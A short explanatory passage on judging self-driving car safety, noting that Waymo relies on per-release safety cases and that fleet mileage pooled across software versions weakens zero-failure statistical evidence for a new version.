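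A fleet's record also comes too late to inform the first decision to let its cars drive alone. Waymo makes that decision with a separate safety case for each release and uses the crash data to check it afterwards. The zero-failure rule assumes the system stays the same throughout the test, but the 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. If an update changes how the networks fail, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version.
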